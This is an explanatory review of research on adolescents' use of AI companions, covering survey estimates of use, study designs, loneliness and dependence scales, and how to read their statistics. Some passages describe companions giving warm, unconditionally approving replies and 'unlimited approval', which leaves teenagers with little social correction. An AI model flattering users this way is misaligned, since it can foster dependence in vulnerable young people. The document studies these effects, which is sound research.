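# Measuring dependence and displacement effects of AI companionship on adolescents

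## AI companions, adolescence and the two questions

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company, friendship, romance, or comfort. Some are dedicated apps, such as Replika and Character.AI. Others are general assistants such as ChatGPT, which the same teenager may use for chemistry homework and for talking about a breakup. Many adolescents (people aged about 10 to 19) now use chatbots in this way. Two worries recur in the research and in legislative hearings. One is that young people will come to need the chatbot, and the other is that it will replace other people in their lives.

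### How a companion works for the person using it

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing whatever the user typed. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) recounts that people felt ELIZA understood them and even asked for time alone with it. Today's AI companions run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text that can reply fluently to almost anything. Developers add features that make the replies seem to come from someone.

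The most visible of these is a persona. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) opened accounts on five popular companion apps and worked through every screen, before and after paying. Replika starts with a long questionnaire about the user's wishes and mental health. It then shows a single animated character in a room that the user can decorate. A "diary" adds to the impression that the character carries on while the app is closed. Paradot gives each character a job, a city, an age, a voice and a photo gallery, and HiWaifu offers a marketplace of anime characters.

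The software maintains its persona over time by storing details from earlier chats and using them in later ones, so a user who mentioned an exam on Monday may get a question about it on Thursday. This memory has often worked badly. Smith and colleagues describe anonymous Replika users on Reddit who had to keep reminding the app of their names and interests.

AI companions also offer availability. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. One poster, in the researchers' paraphrase, valued getting support without "waiting for permission, an appointment, or another person to become available". Because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, the collection illustrates what companions offer but cannot show how common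 any experience is. The researchers infer that prompt replies, a shared history and a recognisable character together produce a feeling of give and take, even in users who know that the software feels nothing.

The replies also tend to be warm and approving, and their wording alone affects how close adolescents feel to a chatbot. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 two short transcripts about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot wrote things like "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it gave similar advice but stated that AI has no feelings. On a five-point scale, the adolescents rated their emotional closeness to the first chatbot at 3.62 on average and to the second at 2.83. Because they were reading someone else's conversation, the result concerns first impressions, not attachment.

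### Companion apps and general assistants

Studying companion apps is not enough to study AI companionship, because a product's label is a poor guide to what it does for a given person. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, separates "companion-first" systems such as Replika from "assistant-first" systems such as ChatGPT, but notes that a user may begin with practical questions and drift into emotional disclosure. The technology is also a poor guide, since companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying systems. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), companions differ from assistants in their purpose and the settings that serve it.

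People's uses of general chatbots and companion apps overlap. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users (average ages 32 and 39) and interviewed 30 people. Some used ChatGPT as a confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. Everyone in the survey spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, so the overlap may be smaller among casual users. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) makes the same point about adolescents' use of general chatbots, which can become companions in private without parents or developers having planned for it.

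Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend on what counts as a companion. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, which it defined as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you ...". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that these included ChatGPT and Claude. The share of users was so high that the organisation's head of research, Michael Robb, wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, according to Education Week (2025). Counting only dedicated apps would undercount users, because it misses teenagers who confide in ChatGPT. Surveys should count companionship use, meaning use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support, whatever the product.

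### Why adolescence matters

During adolescence, young people turn from their parents towards their peers, and they learn different things from each. Their bond with their parents shapes what they expect from anyone close to them. Friends are equals, so neither can settle a quarrel by authority, and adolescents have to practise disagreeing, making up, sharing decisions and giving support. First romances draw on both kinds of relationship. *Children will Love Like You Do*, which followed 164 younger and 272 older adolescents, found that those with better friendships reported better romantic relationships a year later.

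The argument also has a biological side. Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the American Psychological Association that the brain regions behind the craving for attention and approval mature quickly at the start of puberty. The prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses and plans ahead, is not fully mature until the mid-20s. On this account, AI companions offer unlimited approval at the age when approval is most attractive and self-restraint is weakest.

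Neugnot-Cerioli describes how adolescents learn when other people react in ways they didn't expect. If a boy makes a joke expecting a laugh and hurts his friend instead, the mismatch pushes him to revise his picture of his friend and act differently next time. A chatbot that mostly agrees supplies few such mismatches. Smith and colleagues add that a chatbot has no real needs, so its user never has to compromise or make sacrifices for it. The fear is therefore partly that adolescents will lose social practice, which could happen even if they enjoy the chatbot's company.

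Early practice with relationships seems to matter somewhat in the long run. Marabel‐Whitburn, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *The association between parent–child and peer relationship quality in adolescence*, used two long-running studies of 1,117 Australians and 1,512 Dutch people. Those who had good relationships with parents or friends at 10 to 14 tended to report better relationships with partners at 19 to 28, but the gap was about a tenth of the ordinary spread between people, and for friendships alone it could have been zero.

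The developmental case also assumes that time with chatbots replaces time with people. Prinstein told the senators that every hour an adolescent spends with a chatbot is an hour without practice with humans, but the same is true of any hour spent alone. The adolescent loses human contact only if they would otherwise have spent that hour with people rather than, for example, watching videos.

### The two questions

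The dependence question is whether using AI for companionship leads adolescents to need the chatbot to manage their feelings, so that they are distressed without it or struggle to cut down. The displacement question is whether adolescents have less human contact, or are less inclined to turn to people for support, because they use AI for companionship.

Dependence and displacement can each occur without the other, as two invented cases show. In the first, Ines is 15. She plays handball twice a week, sees the same friends as last year and talks to her sister about most things. Every night she also chats with a companion character until she feels calm enough to sleep. When the service went down one evening, she cried and could not settle. She has tried to stop twice and lasted less than a week each time. Ines depends on the chatbot but has lost no human contact to it.

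Callum is 16 and used to ring his cousin on the walk home from school. Since the autumn he has told a chatbot about his day instead, and he now rings his cousin about once a fortnight. When his parents blocked the app for a week, he didn't mind and started ringing again. He does not need the chatbot, yet it has displaced a relationship. Suppose, however, that his cousin had started working afternoons that autumn. The calls would have stopped anyway, and Callum would have been using the chatbot to fill a gap. His phone records and chat history would look the same in both cases.

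### Three kinds of study

Researchers have three main ways of telling such stories apart, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

The cheapest kind of study is a one-time survey. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The question covered all kinds of AI, including summaries in search results, so this is not a finding about companionship. Common Sense Media suggests that heavy use may make children lonely, or that lonely children may seek out AI. Something else, such as a move to a new school, could also cause both. A one-time survey can show how common something is and what goes along with it, but it cannot determine which of these explanations is right.

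In a panel study, researchers question the same people two or more times, so they can see which changes came first. If adolescents who are lonelier in September use chatbots more in January, even compared with others who used them equally in September, that is some evidence that loneliness comes first. Researchers can improve on this with a "within-person" comparison, which measures each person against their own average. This rules out the influence of stable differences between people, such as shyness or family income, but not of things that change. For example, a breakup in November could raise both loneliness and chatbot use by January, making it look as though one had led to the other.

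A randomised experiment deals with that problem by assigning people to groups by chance. Suppose researchers draw lots to give 200 sixteen-year-olds a companion for a month and ask another 200 to do without. Apart from chance differences, the two groups start out alike, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so if their loneliness later differs by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference. But the result covers only one product for one month, among volunteers who might never have sought out a companion themselves. For people who already use one, researchers can have a random half give it up for a while, which is called a deactivation experiment.

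### Measuring loneliness and reading the results

Many of these studies measure loneliness, most often with some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The third version, which the psychologist Daniel Russell published in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), has 20 questions. Some are negative, such as "How often do you feel left out?", and others are positive, such as one on how often the person feels included in a circle of friends. According to SPARQtools, a collection of research measures, respondents answer each question on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Researchers reverse the scores on the positive questions and add up all 20, so totals run from 20 to 80 and a higher total means more loneliness.

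Russell found the scale reliable in students, nurses, teachers and elderly people. Adolescents often get a shorter form. *Lonely children and adolescents are less healthy and report less social support* used four questions with a total score from 0 to 16, and notes that no standard cut-off marks a child as lonely. Short forms can also be unreliable. *A Systematic Review of the Development and Psychometric Properties of Loneliness Measures* lists a study of 1,354 young Zimbabweans, average age 17.5, who answered an earlier UCLA version. Internal consistency, which approaches 1 when answers to different questions rise and fall together, was about 0.7 for the 20 questions and below 0.4 for a set of four. Every version measures a feeling, so a good score does not rule out displacement. A teenager whose chatbot keeps her from feeling lonely could score well while seeing fewer and fewer people.

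Because scales differ, researchers usually report results in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. In the Zimbabwean sample it was 7.62 points, so an effect of 0.10 standard deviations is about three quarters of a point on a scale from 20 to 80, less than one step on one question. It would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. An effect may be a gap between two groups, such as users and non-users. A "standardised coefficient" of 0.10 is usually a slope, meaning that people whose chatbot use is one standard deviation higher are 0.10 standard deviations lonelier.

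Suppose that a study of 2,400 adolescents, half of them companionship users, finds the users 0.10 standard deviations lonelier, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.18. The interval, which runs from almost nothing to about 1.4 points, is the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true gap. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large in either direction if the true gap were zero, would be about 0.014. It is not the probability that the finding is wrong. With only 600 adolescents, the same 0.10 gap would have an interval from −0.06 to 0.26 and a p-value of about 0.22, and researchers could not tell a small harm from a small benefit.

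Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, but this cutoff can make similar results look different. In Marabel‐Whitburn and colleagues' Australian data, good relationships with parents were associated with partner relationships that were 0.12 standard deviations better (interval 0.02 to 0.22, p = 0.019). For good friendships the figure was 0.10 (interval 0.00 to 0.21, p = 0.073). Only the first result is significant, though the two estimates are practically the same. Intervals and p-values also don't protect against a bad comparison. If lonely adolescents are the ones who take up companions, a bigger survey will only measure the misleading gap between users and non-users more precisely.

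Whether an average increase in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations is small enough to ignore depends on how it is distributed among adolescents. If everyone's loneliness rose by that much and scores were normally distributed, the share of adolescents more than two standard deviations above the old average would grow from about 2.3% to 2.9%. The average increase would be the same if one adolescent in ten became one standard deviation lonelier and the rest were unaffected.

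## How many adolescents use AI for companionship, and what they say about it

Published estimates of how many adolescents use AI for companionship range from 12% to 72%. Sampling error usually accounts for only three or four percentage points in surveys of this size. Most of the difference comes from what researchers asked, what period they asked about and whose answers they counted. Company records would not give a reliable count either, because some companion platforms are officially for adults but let users state their own age (Robb and Mann, 2025, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*). A 14-year-old who claims to be 19 is therefore recorded as an adult.

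### What each survey asked

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% of American 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion at least once, in a survey where ChatGPT could count as a companion. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, collected the answers between 30 April and 14 May 2025. According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 719 of the teenagers came from a panel built by random sampling and 341 from a panel without random selection.

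Regular use was less common. In CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary for California's school boards, 52% of the teenagers used companions at least a few times a month, including 21% who used them a few times a week and 13% who used them daily. About a third of all the teenagers had used companions for social interaction or relationships, which covered role-play, romance, emotional support, friendship and practising conversations. This third is a better estimate of companionship use than the 72%, though it still includes teenagers who may have used a companion only once, to practise for something like a job interview.

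The 72% is questionable as a measure of companionship. According to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), Common Sense Media contrasted companions with AI assistants, image generators and homework tools. But ChatGPT can be a companion or an assistant, so respondents had to decide for themselves which it was in a given chat. The figure is also implausibly high, because companion users cannot outnumber chatbot users, and a few months later the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 64% of teenagers of the same ages used chatbots for any purpose. Many of the 72% were probably thinking of ordinary chatbot use.

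The lowest figure comes from that Pew survey. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. The polling firm Ipsos recruited them through their parents and surveyed them between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Of all the teenagers, 16% had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.AI for casual conversation, and 12% had used one for emotional support or advice. More had used one to search for information (57%) or get help with schoolwork (54%). Some teenagers presumably used chatbots for both conversation and support, so the share who had done at least one lies between 16% and 28%.

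In a survey published in 2025 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, 42% of high-school students said that they *or someone they knew* had used AI for companionship, and 19% said the same of romantic relationships with AI. These figures are much quoted, but they don't measure how many students had used AI in these ways themselves. Suppose that 10% of students use AI for companionship, and that each student answers for themselves and four friends. If users were spread at random, the chance that at least one of the five is a user would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. By the same calculation, the 19% figure would result if about 4% of students had had a romantic relationship with AI. The true shares could be higher or lower, because friends resemble each other, students know more than four people, and they often don't know what their friends do with a chatbot.

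For its 2026 census of children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media dropped the word "companion" and asked how often children used AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". Among those who used AI at all, 37% had done so, and 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it. The overlap between these groups is unknown. The new wording improves on the 2025 survey's because children don't have to decide whether a product is a "companion" before answering.

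There is less evidence from outside the United States. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed nearly 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in late 2025 for its report *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*. Teenagers in all three countries used AI mainly for learning and research.

The same laboratory worked with the polling company Gallup on a much larger study, published in November 2026, of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, adds that the fieldwork ran from 28 May to 21 August and that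 the Pinterest Impact Fund supported it. Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries. People who join such panels may spend more time online than others their age, which could push the 33% up. The sample also includes many adults, so the figure does not describe adolescents alone.

Two further surveys show how much the result depends on the term used. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports research by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, in which more than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed in 11 countries said they had an AI companion. A survey described by KEYT, a Californian television station, counted only young people in relationships with "personified AI" characters and found a share of 15%.

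| Survey | Ages and place | What counted | How often | Whose answers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 13–17, US | Using an AI companion | Ever | All teenagers | 72% |
| Same survey | 13–17, US | Using an AI companion | A few times a month or more | All teenagers | 52% |
| Same survey | 13–17, US | Using one for social interaction or relationships | Ever | All teenagers | About 33% |
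| McClain and colleagues, 2025 data | 13–17, US | Casual conversation with a chatbot | Ever | All teenagers | 16% |
| Same survey | 13–17, US | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | Ever | All teenagers | 12% |
| Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025 | High-school students, US | AI for companionship | Ever | Students, about themselves or someone they know | 42% |
| Same survey | High-school students, US | Romantic relationship with AI | Ever | Students, about themselves or someone they know | 19% |
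| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 9–17, US | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | Ever | Children who use AI | 37% |
| Gallup, reported by Gault, 2026 | 15–22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | Any use | All respondents | 33% |
| Young Life, reported by Crossmap News, 2026 | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | Having an AI companion | At present | All respondents | Over a third |

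### How one question can give five figures

In the 2026 census, the share of children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI depends on the group it is calculated from. The figure is 37% of the 1,032 children who used AI, or about 382 children, and 32% of all 1,204 children surveyed.

The 37% also includes children who very rarely discuss their feelings with AI. Of the AI users, 14% did so less than once a month, 10% monthly, 8% weekly and 5% daily. Among all children, about 20% did so at least monthly, about 11% at least weekly and about 4% daily. Both 37% and 4% are accurate if reported with the group and frequency they describe.

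Older AI users were also more likely to have discussed their feelings with AI. Among users aged 9 to 12, 29% had done so, compared with 39% at 13 to 15 and 48% at 16 to 17. Combining these shares with the proportion of each age group that uses AI gives an estimate of about 38% of all 13- to 17-year-olds. Less than six months earlier, McClain and colleagues found that 12% of the same age group in the same country had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, so the newer figure is about three times as high.

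Growth in use is unlikely to explain a threefold gap in so short a time, and the difference in wording probably explains more of it. A boy who types "my coach benched me and I'm annoyed" has discussed a personal problem, but he might not say he was looking for emotional support. Common Sense Media also offered "less than once a month" as an answer, which may have prompted teenagers to count a single conversation they would otherwise have forgotten. Asking the same teenagers both questions would show how much of the gap is due to wording.

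In the United States, probably about a third of children aged 9 to 17 have talked to AI about their feelings at some time, and probably about one in ten do so every week. The weekly figure is more useful for studying dependence or displacement, because a single conversation is unlikely to cause either. Neither figure can safely be applied to other countries, because AI use varies between them. Gault reports that in Gallup's study, 20% of 15- to 22-year-olds in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy.

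### What young people say about AI and their friends

In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 80% of the teenagers prioritised real friendships, and half distrusted advice from AI. Yet about one in three found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends. Among those who had used companions, about one in three had chosen to discuss something important or serious with the AI instead of a person. Companion users made up 72% of the sample, so this is about 24% of all the teenagers surveyed.

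In its 2026 census, Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, if they had the choice. A trusted adult was the first choice for 56%, a friend for 32% and an AI chatbot for 5%. The 5% is compatible with the 24%, because a girl who normally confides in her best friend may have asked a chatbot about a quarrel with that friend. She would count towards the 24% but not the 5%.

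AI was more often the children's first choice for other subjects, with 12% choosing it for questions about health or their bodies and 23% for schoolwork. Among daily AI users, 27% would take a health question to a chatbot before any person. If AI is taking over part of the role of parents and teachers, it seems to be doing so much more as a source of answers than as a confidant.

Overall, 5% of children would go to a chatbot first about their feelings, but this rose to 14% among those who often felt lonely, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never did. It was 16% among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, and 2% among those who rated it at 9 or 10. Most children in the loneliest and unhappiest groups still preferred a person. Among AI users, 48% of children who found it hard to make friends had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of those who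 did not find it hard at all.

A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, or about 8% of all the children surveyed, said they sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Of this group, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. The census does not record how many followed the advice.

Other surveys asked less precise questions and found similar results. In the survey described by KEYT, 53% of young people said they used AI alongside human support, not instead of it. In Young Life's study, most of the young people with AI companions said they opened up to the chatbot more easily than to certain friends or family members. This is weak evidence of a preference for AI, because most people have some friends or relatives they find it hard to confide in.

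Gallup asked young people to rate the quality of their AI companionship. Almost half of Australian users rated it highly, compared with only 12% of Polish users. In most countries, the most common rating was a middling one. Gallup advises caution in comparing these ratings with those for human friends, because people may expect less of a chatbot. A high rating could mean that the AI was as supportive as a good friend, or only that it was good for a chatbot.

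People who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers, quoted by Gault, warn that their findings cannot show what causes the link.

### What these answers can show about substitution

The Gallup figures imply that most young people who use AI for companionship have at least one close friend they see in person. A median of 93% of respondents across the 16 countries had such a friend. Even if all of the remaining 7% used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who did. This estimate is rough because it treats figures from 16 countries as if they described one population. Companionship users may also see their friends less than they used to.

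Comparisons between AI and friends cannot show such a change. Suppose a 14-year-old spent 12 hours a week with her friends last year, and now spends eight with them and three with an AI companion. She can still truthfully say she spends more time with her friends, although she sees them a third less. A boy who has just moved to a new town might spend more time with a chatbot than with friends because he hasn't made any yet. His answer would look more worrying than hers, even though the chatbot hasn't reduced his time with friends.

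Answers about satisfaction also don't show whether a teenager has withdrawn from her friends. She may find a chatbot as satisfying as her friends because it is very good company or because they are unkind.

The question about discussing serious matters with AI "instead of real people" comes closest to measuring substitution, because respondents make the comparison themselves. But a teenager who would otherwise have told his sister about a panic attack can give the same answer as one who would have told nobody, and for whom the chatbot may have been a first step towards talking about it. The question also doesn't distinguish a single occasion from a nightly habit.

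Time with a chatbot may also replace time alone, such as time spent scrolling. In the Gallup study, six in ten respondents often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely. *Исследование* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, reports that only 4% of the Gallup study's young respondents had a close friend at a distance and none they met in person. That figure concerns human friends, but it suggests that close ties through a screen usually exist alongside offline friendships.

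Common Sense Media plans to survey new groups of children in later years. If it keeps the wording the same, it will be able to see whether the share who would take their feelings to a chatbot first rises from 5%. Because each survey will question different children, the results will not show whether those who came to prefer AI had previously confided in someone else.

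## What counts as dependence, and how it is measured

Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot to regulate one's feelings, together with either distress when it is unavailable or difficulty cutting down. Counting the adolescents who talk to AI about their feelings does not show how many of them need to. A boy who swears when the app crashes but then calms down by playing music is only annoyed. If he has no other way of calming down, he is probably dependent.

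### What dependence is not

Frequent use refers only to how much someone uses a chatbot, and even very heavy use may be easy to give up. A habit is something people do without deciding to, like opening an app whenever they sit down on the bus. Breaking it takes attention but usually causes little distress. Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot or its character. A girl who is attached to a character may miss it on holiday and grieve if the company deletes it, yet still have other ways of cheering herself up.

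Reliance on AI for tasks is hard to distinguish from emotional dependence because both can produce strong feelings. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT may panic if it goes down the night before the deadline. But she is panicking about the essay, so an extension would calm her as well as getting ChatGPT back would.

Addiction is a clinical term for a more serious condition, in which a person loses control over an activity and continues despite severe harm. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies, reports that there is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. Problematic use is a looser term for use that a person cannot control well and that harms their sleep, schoolwork, health or relationships. It does not require an emotional need, so it can include a boy who keeps role-playing until three in the morning because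 the story is exciting.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a 15-year-old writes fantasy stories with a chatbot for three hours a day. He stops during exams without much trouble, and on a camping trip with no signal he reads instead. He is not dependent, despite the hours he spends. Those hours may still displace sleep or time with friends, which is worth measuring separately. He would count as dependent if he wrote to keep anxiety away and could not settle during the exam weeks.

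Now suppose a 13-year-old chats for ten minutes a night and cannot sleep without it. She spends 70 minutes a week with the chatbot, an eighteenth of his total, so any time-based measure would rank her far below him. But dependence depends on what the chat does for her. If an audiobook would work as well after a few nights, she just has a bedtime routine. If she lies awake worrying because only the chatbot calms her, she is emotionally dependent. Even then, her use isn't problematic while she sleeps well and the rest of her life is in order, but she would struggle if the service closed.

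Time may be a poor guide to dependence among older users too. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Those who considered themselves dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the others typically did so several times a week, but the length of their sessions did not differ significantly.

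### What the scales borrow from addiction research

Many questionnaires on AI dependence take their criteria from research on gambling, gaming and other behavioural addictions. A common framework, from the psychologist Mark Griffiths, has six components. Salience means that an activity dominates a person's thoughts, and mood modification means that they use it to feel better or to escape. Tolerance is needing more of the activity to get the same effect. Withdrawal is distress when going without it, and relapse is returning to it after trying to stop. Conflict includes quarrels with other people about the activity, neglect of other parts of life, and the person's own guilt.

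But a teenager with a new best friend would show most of these signs, and nobody would call this an illness. She thinks about him all day, feels better after talking to him, wants more and more time together and misses him when he is away. Her parents complain about her homework. After a quarrel she vows never to speak to him again, then rings him the next day.

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, apply the same objection to chatbot use. They point out that a bond with a chatbot is not necessarily harmful and that some users benefit from it, so counting addiction-like signs could classify harmless or even helpful relationships as disorders. Dagnino and colleagues add that people often report such signs without any real impairment.

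Defenders of the framework can reply that some chatbot users do describe withdrawal, tolerance and compulsive use, and that ignoring these reports would leave those users without help. Dagnino and colleagues suggest accommodating both views by treating reliance, habit and attachment as problematic only when they bring functional impairment, loss of control or distress.

That condition rules out most friendships and most homework, but distress remains a weak criterion because people also grieve for friends they have lost. How an adolescent recovers helps distinguish dependence from grief. A girl who cries when her favourite character disappears depended on it if she cannot calm down until it returns, but only valued it if she goes to her sister for comfort.

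Dagnino and colleagues also think the addiction framework is incomplete. A gambling machine does not adapt to a player's emotional state or imitate understanding, so criteria written for gambling don't cover someone who comes to prefer a chatbot's company to that of people. A questionnaire based on those criteria could count too many users as addicted and still miss this preference, which is one of the main worries about companions.

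### The main questionnaires

Several scales began as measures of something else. Dagnino and colleagues list the AI Dependence Scale, which was adapted from a smartphone addiction scale and was used in a panel study of 3,843 adolescents. The version in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* has five statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), for a total of 5 to 20. One statement is about feeling anxious and upset without AI, and another about having failed to cut down on using it. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI* used eight items on a five-point scale, including "I rely too much on AI".

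The items don't specify what the AI is used for. Suppose the girl who cannot sleep strongly agrees that she is anxious without AI but strongly disagrees with the other four statements, because she has never tried to cut down and does her own homework. She would score 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. A student who uses AI for all his coursework and agrees with every statement would score 15. The scale would rank him as far more dependent, which may be right for AI in general but is wrong for emotional dependence.

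Other scales also draw on addiction research. The scale in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* derives from the Internet Addiction Test, although its developers define dependency as reliance on AI for thinking and working, not as addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale follows the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Dagnino and colleagues found a study of AI friendship apps that used seven items from a scale of fast-food addiction.

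Scales written for AI often concentrate on study. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes the AIDep-22, a 22-item scale with separate parts for emotional dependence, functional dependence, cognitive dependence and loss of control. Even its sample item for emotional dependence, "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI", could describe a student before a deadline. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* uses nine of the 22 items and omits the emotional part, so two studies that name the same scale may be measuring different things. The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, used in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, combines excessive trust in a chatbot's replies with compulsive use and difficulty functioning without the chatbot.

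A smaller group of scales deals with relationships. The LLM-D12 separates "relationship dependency" from reliance on AI for decisions and tasks, which is a clear improvement. But the relationship items in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) include "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" and "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". These describe companionship use, and someone who agrees with both could still stop using the chatbot without difficulty. Another item, about AI making the user's social life more engaging, describes a benefit.

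The HAABI scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) comes closer to measuring need. It includes "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI" and a reverse-scored statement that losing access would cause no distress. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) rates attachment, salience, tolerance and withdrawal separately, so researchers can identify someone who is very attached to a companion but copes well without it.

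The best-tested measure for adolescents comes from *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the craving items from a scale of emotional dependence in close human relationships and reworded them for AI. Five experts reviewed the wording, and the researchers tested it on adolescents before giving the five items to 1,589 Chinese pupils with an average age of 14.6. They define the result as emotional reliance on AI, which they distinguish from addiction and problematic use, so measuring loss of control requires separate questions.

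| Scale | Where the criteria come from | Sample item or content | Items and scoring | Who answered it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Dependence Scale | Smartphone addiction | "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence" | 5 items, each 1–4 | Chinese college students |
| AIDep-22 | Written for students' use of AI | "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first" | 22 items, each 1–5 | Chinese university students |
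| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | Earlier technology scales and interviews | Trust, compulsive use, difficulty functioning without chatbots | 8 items, each 1–7 | University students |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Internet gaming disorder | Becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot | Each item 1–4 | Americans aged 18–25, in Milton and colleagues' survey |
| Affective Dependence Scale, reworded for AI | Emotional dependence | "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | Each item 1–5 | The same Americans aged 18–25 |
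| Yang and colleagues' scale | Dependence in close human relationships | Emotional need for AI | 5 items | Chinese pupils, average age 14.6 |

None of these measures has an established score above which an adolescent counts as dependent. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, so researchers treat its scores as a matter of degree. When researchers do set cut-offs, the percentage of users they classify as dependent varies with the cut-offs they choose. Diel and colleagues report a study of 1,000 chatbot users in which researchers used their own questionnaire and classified 76% as lightly to moderately dependent. Without a comparison against clinical assessments, that figure doesn't show that three quarters of users have a disorder.

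### Whether the scales measure dependence

Most of these scales have high internal consistency, such as 0.89 for the five-item AI Dependence Scale and 0.95 for Yang and colleagues' scale. High consistency is little evidence of what the items measure, since five rewordings of "I like using AI" would probably be just as consistent.

Dagnino and colleagues found that the items researchers used often didn't match what they said they were studying. Eight of the 37 studies examined emotional dependence, but only three of these measured it as an emotional relationship, while the other five used addiction-style measures. One scale combined "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" with "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". A total score from those items can't distinguish a lonely teenager from one who uses ChatGPT instead of a search engine.

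Mixed scales can also create misleading correlations. In another study that Dagnino and colleagues examined, researchers related scores on a dependence scale to a separate measure of AI anxiety. The dependence scale itself contained items on anxiety about AI, so some correlation was inevitable. The same would happen if a dependence scale included items on feeling alone and researchers used it to test whether dependent people were lonelier.

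Diel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a broader review of 119 articles, 36 of which concerned AI dependence. They warn that some scales confuse emotional with functional dependence, while others measure strong attachment without any sign of dependence. They found no scale that researchers had checked against clinical descriptions or the judgement of a third party, such as a clinician who had interviewed the user. For adolescents, a parent's report could also help, though parents may not know that their child uses a chatbot.

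Yang and colleagues have dealt with part of this criticism. Among 1,676 pupils who completed both questionnaires, the correlation between scores on their scale and scores for addiction to short videos was only 0.22, so the scale probably measures something specific to AI rather than a general difficulty putting the phone down. But they did not compare the scale with how often pupils used AI, with problematic AI use or with impairment in daily life, so a high score might still reflect enthusiasm more than need.

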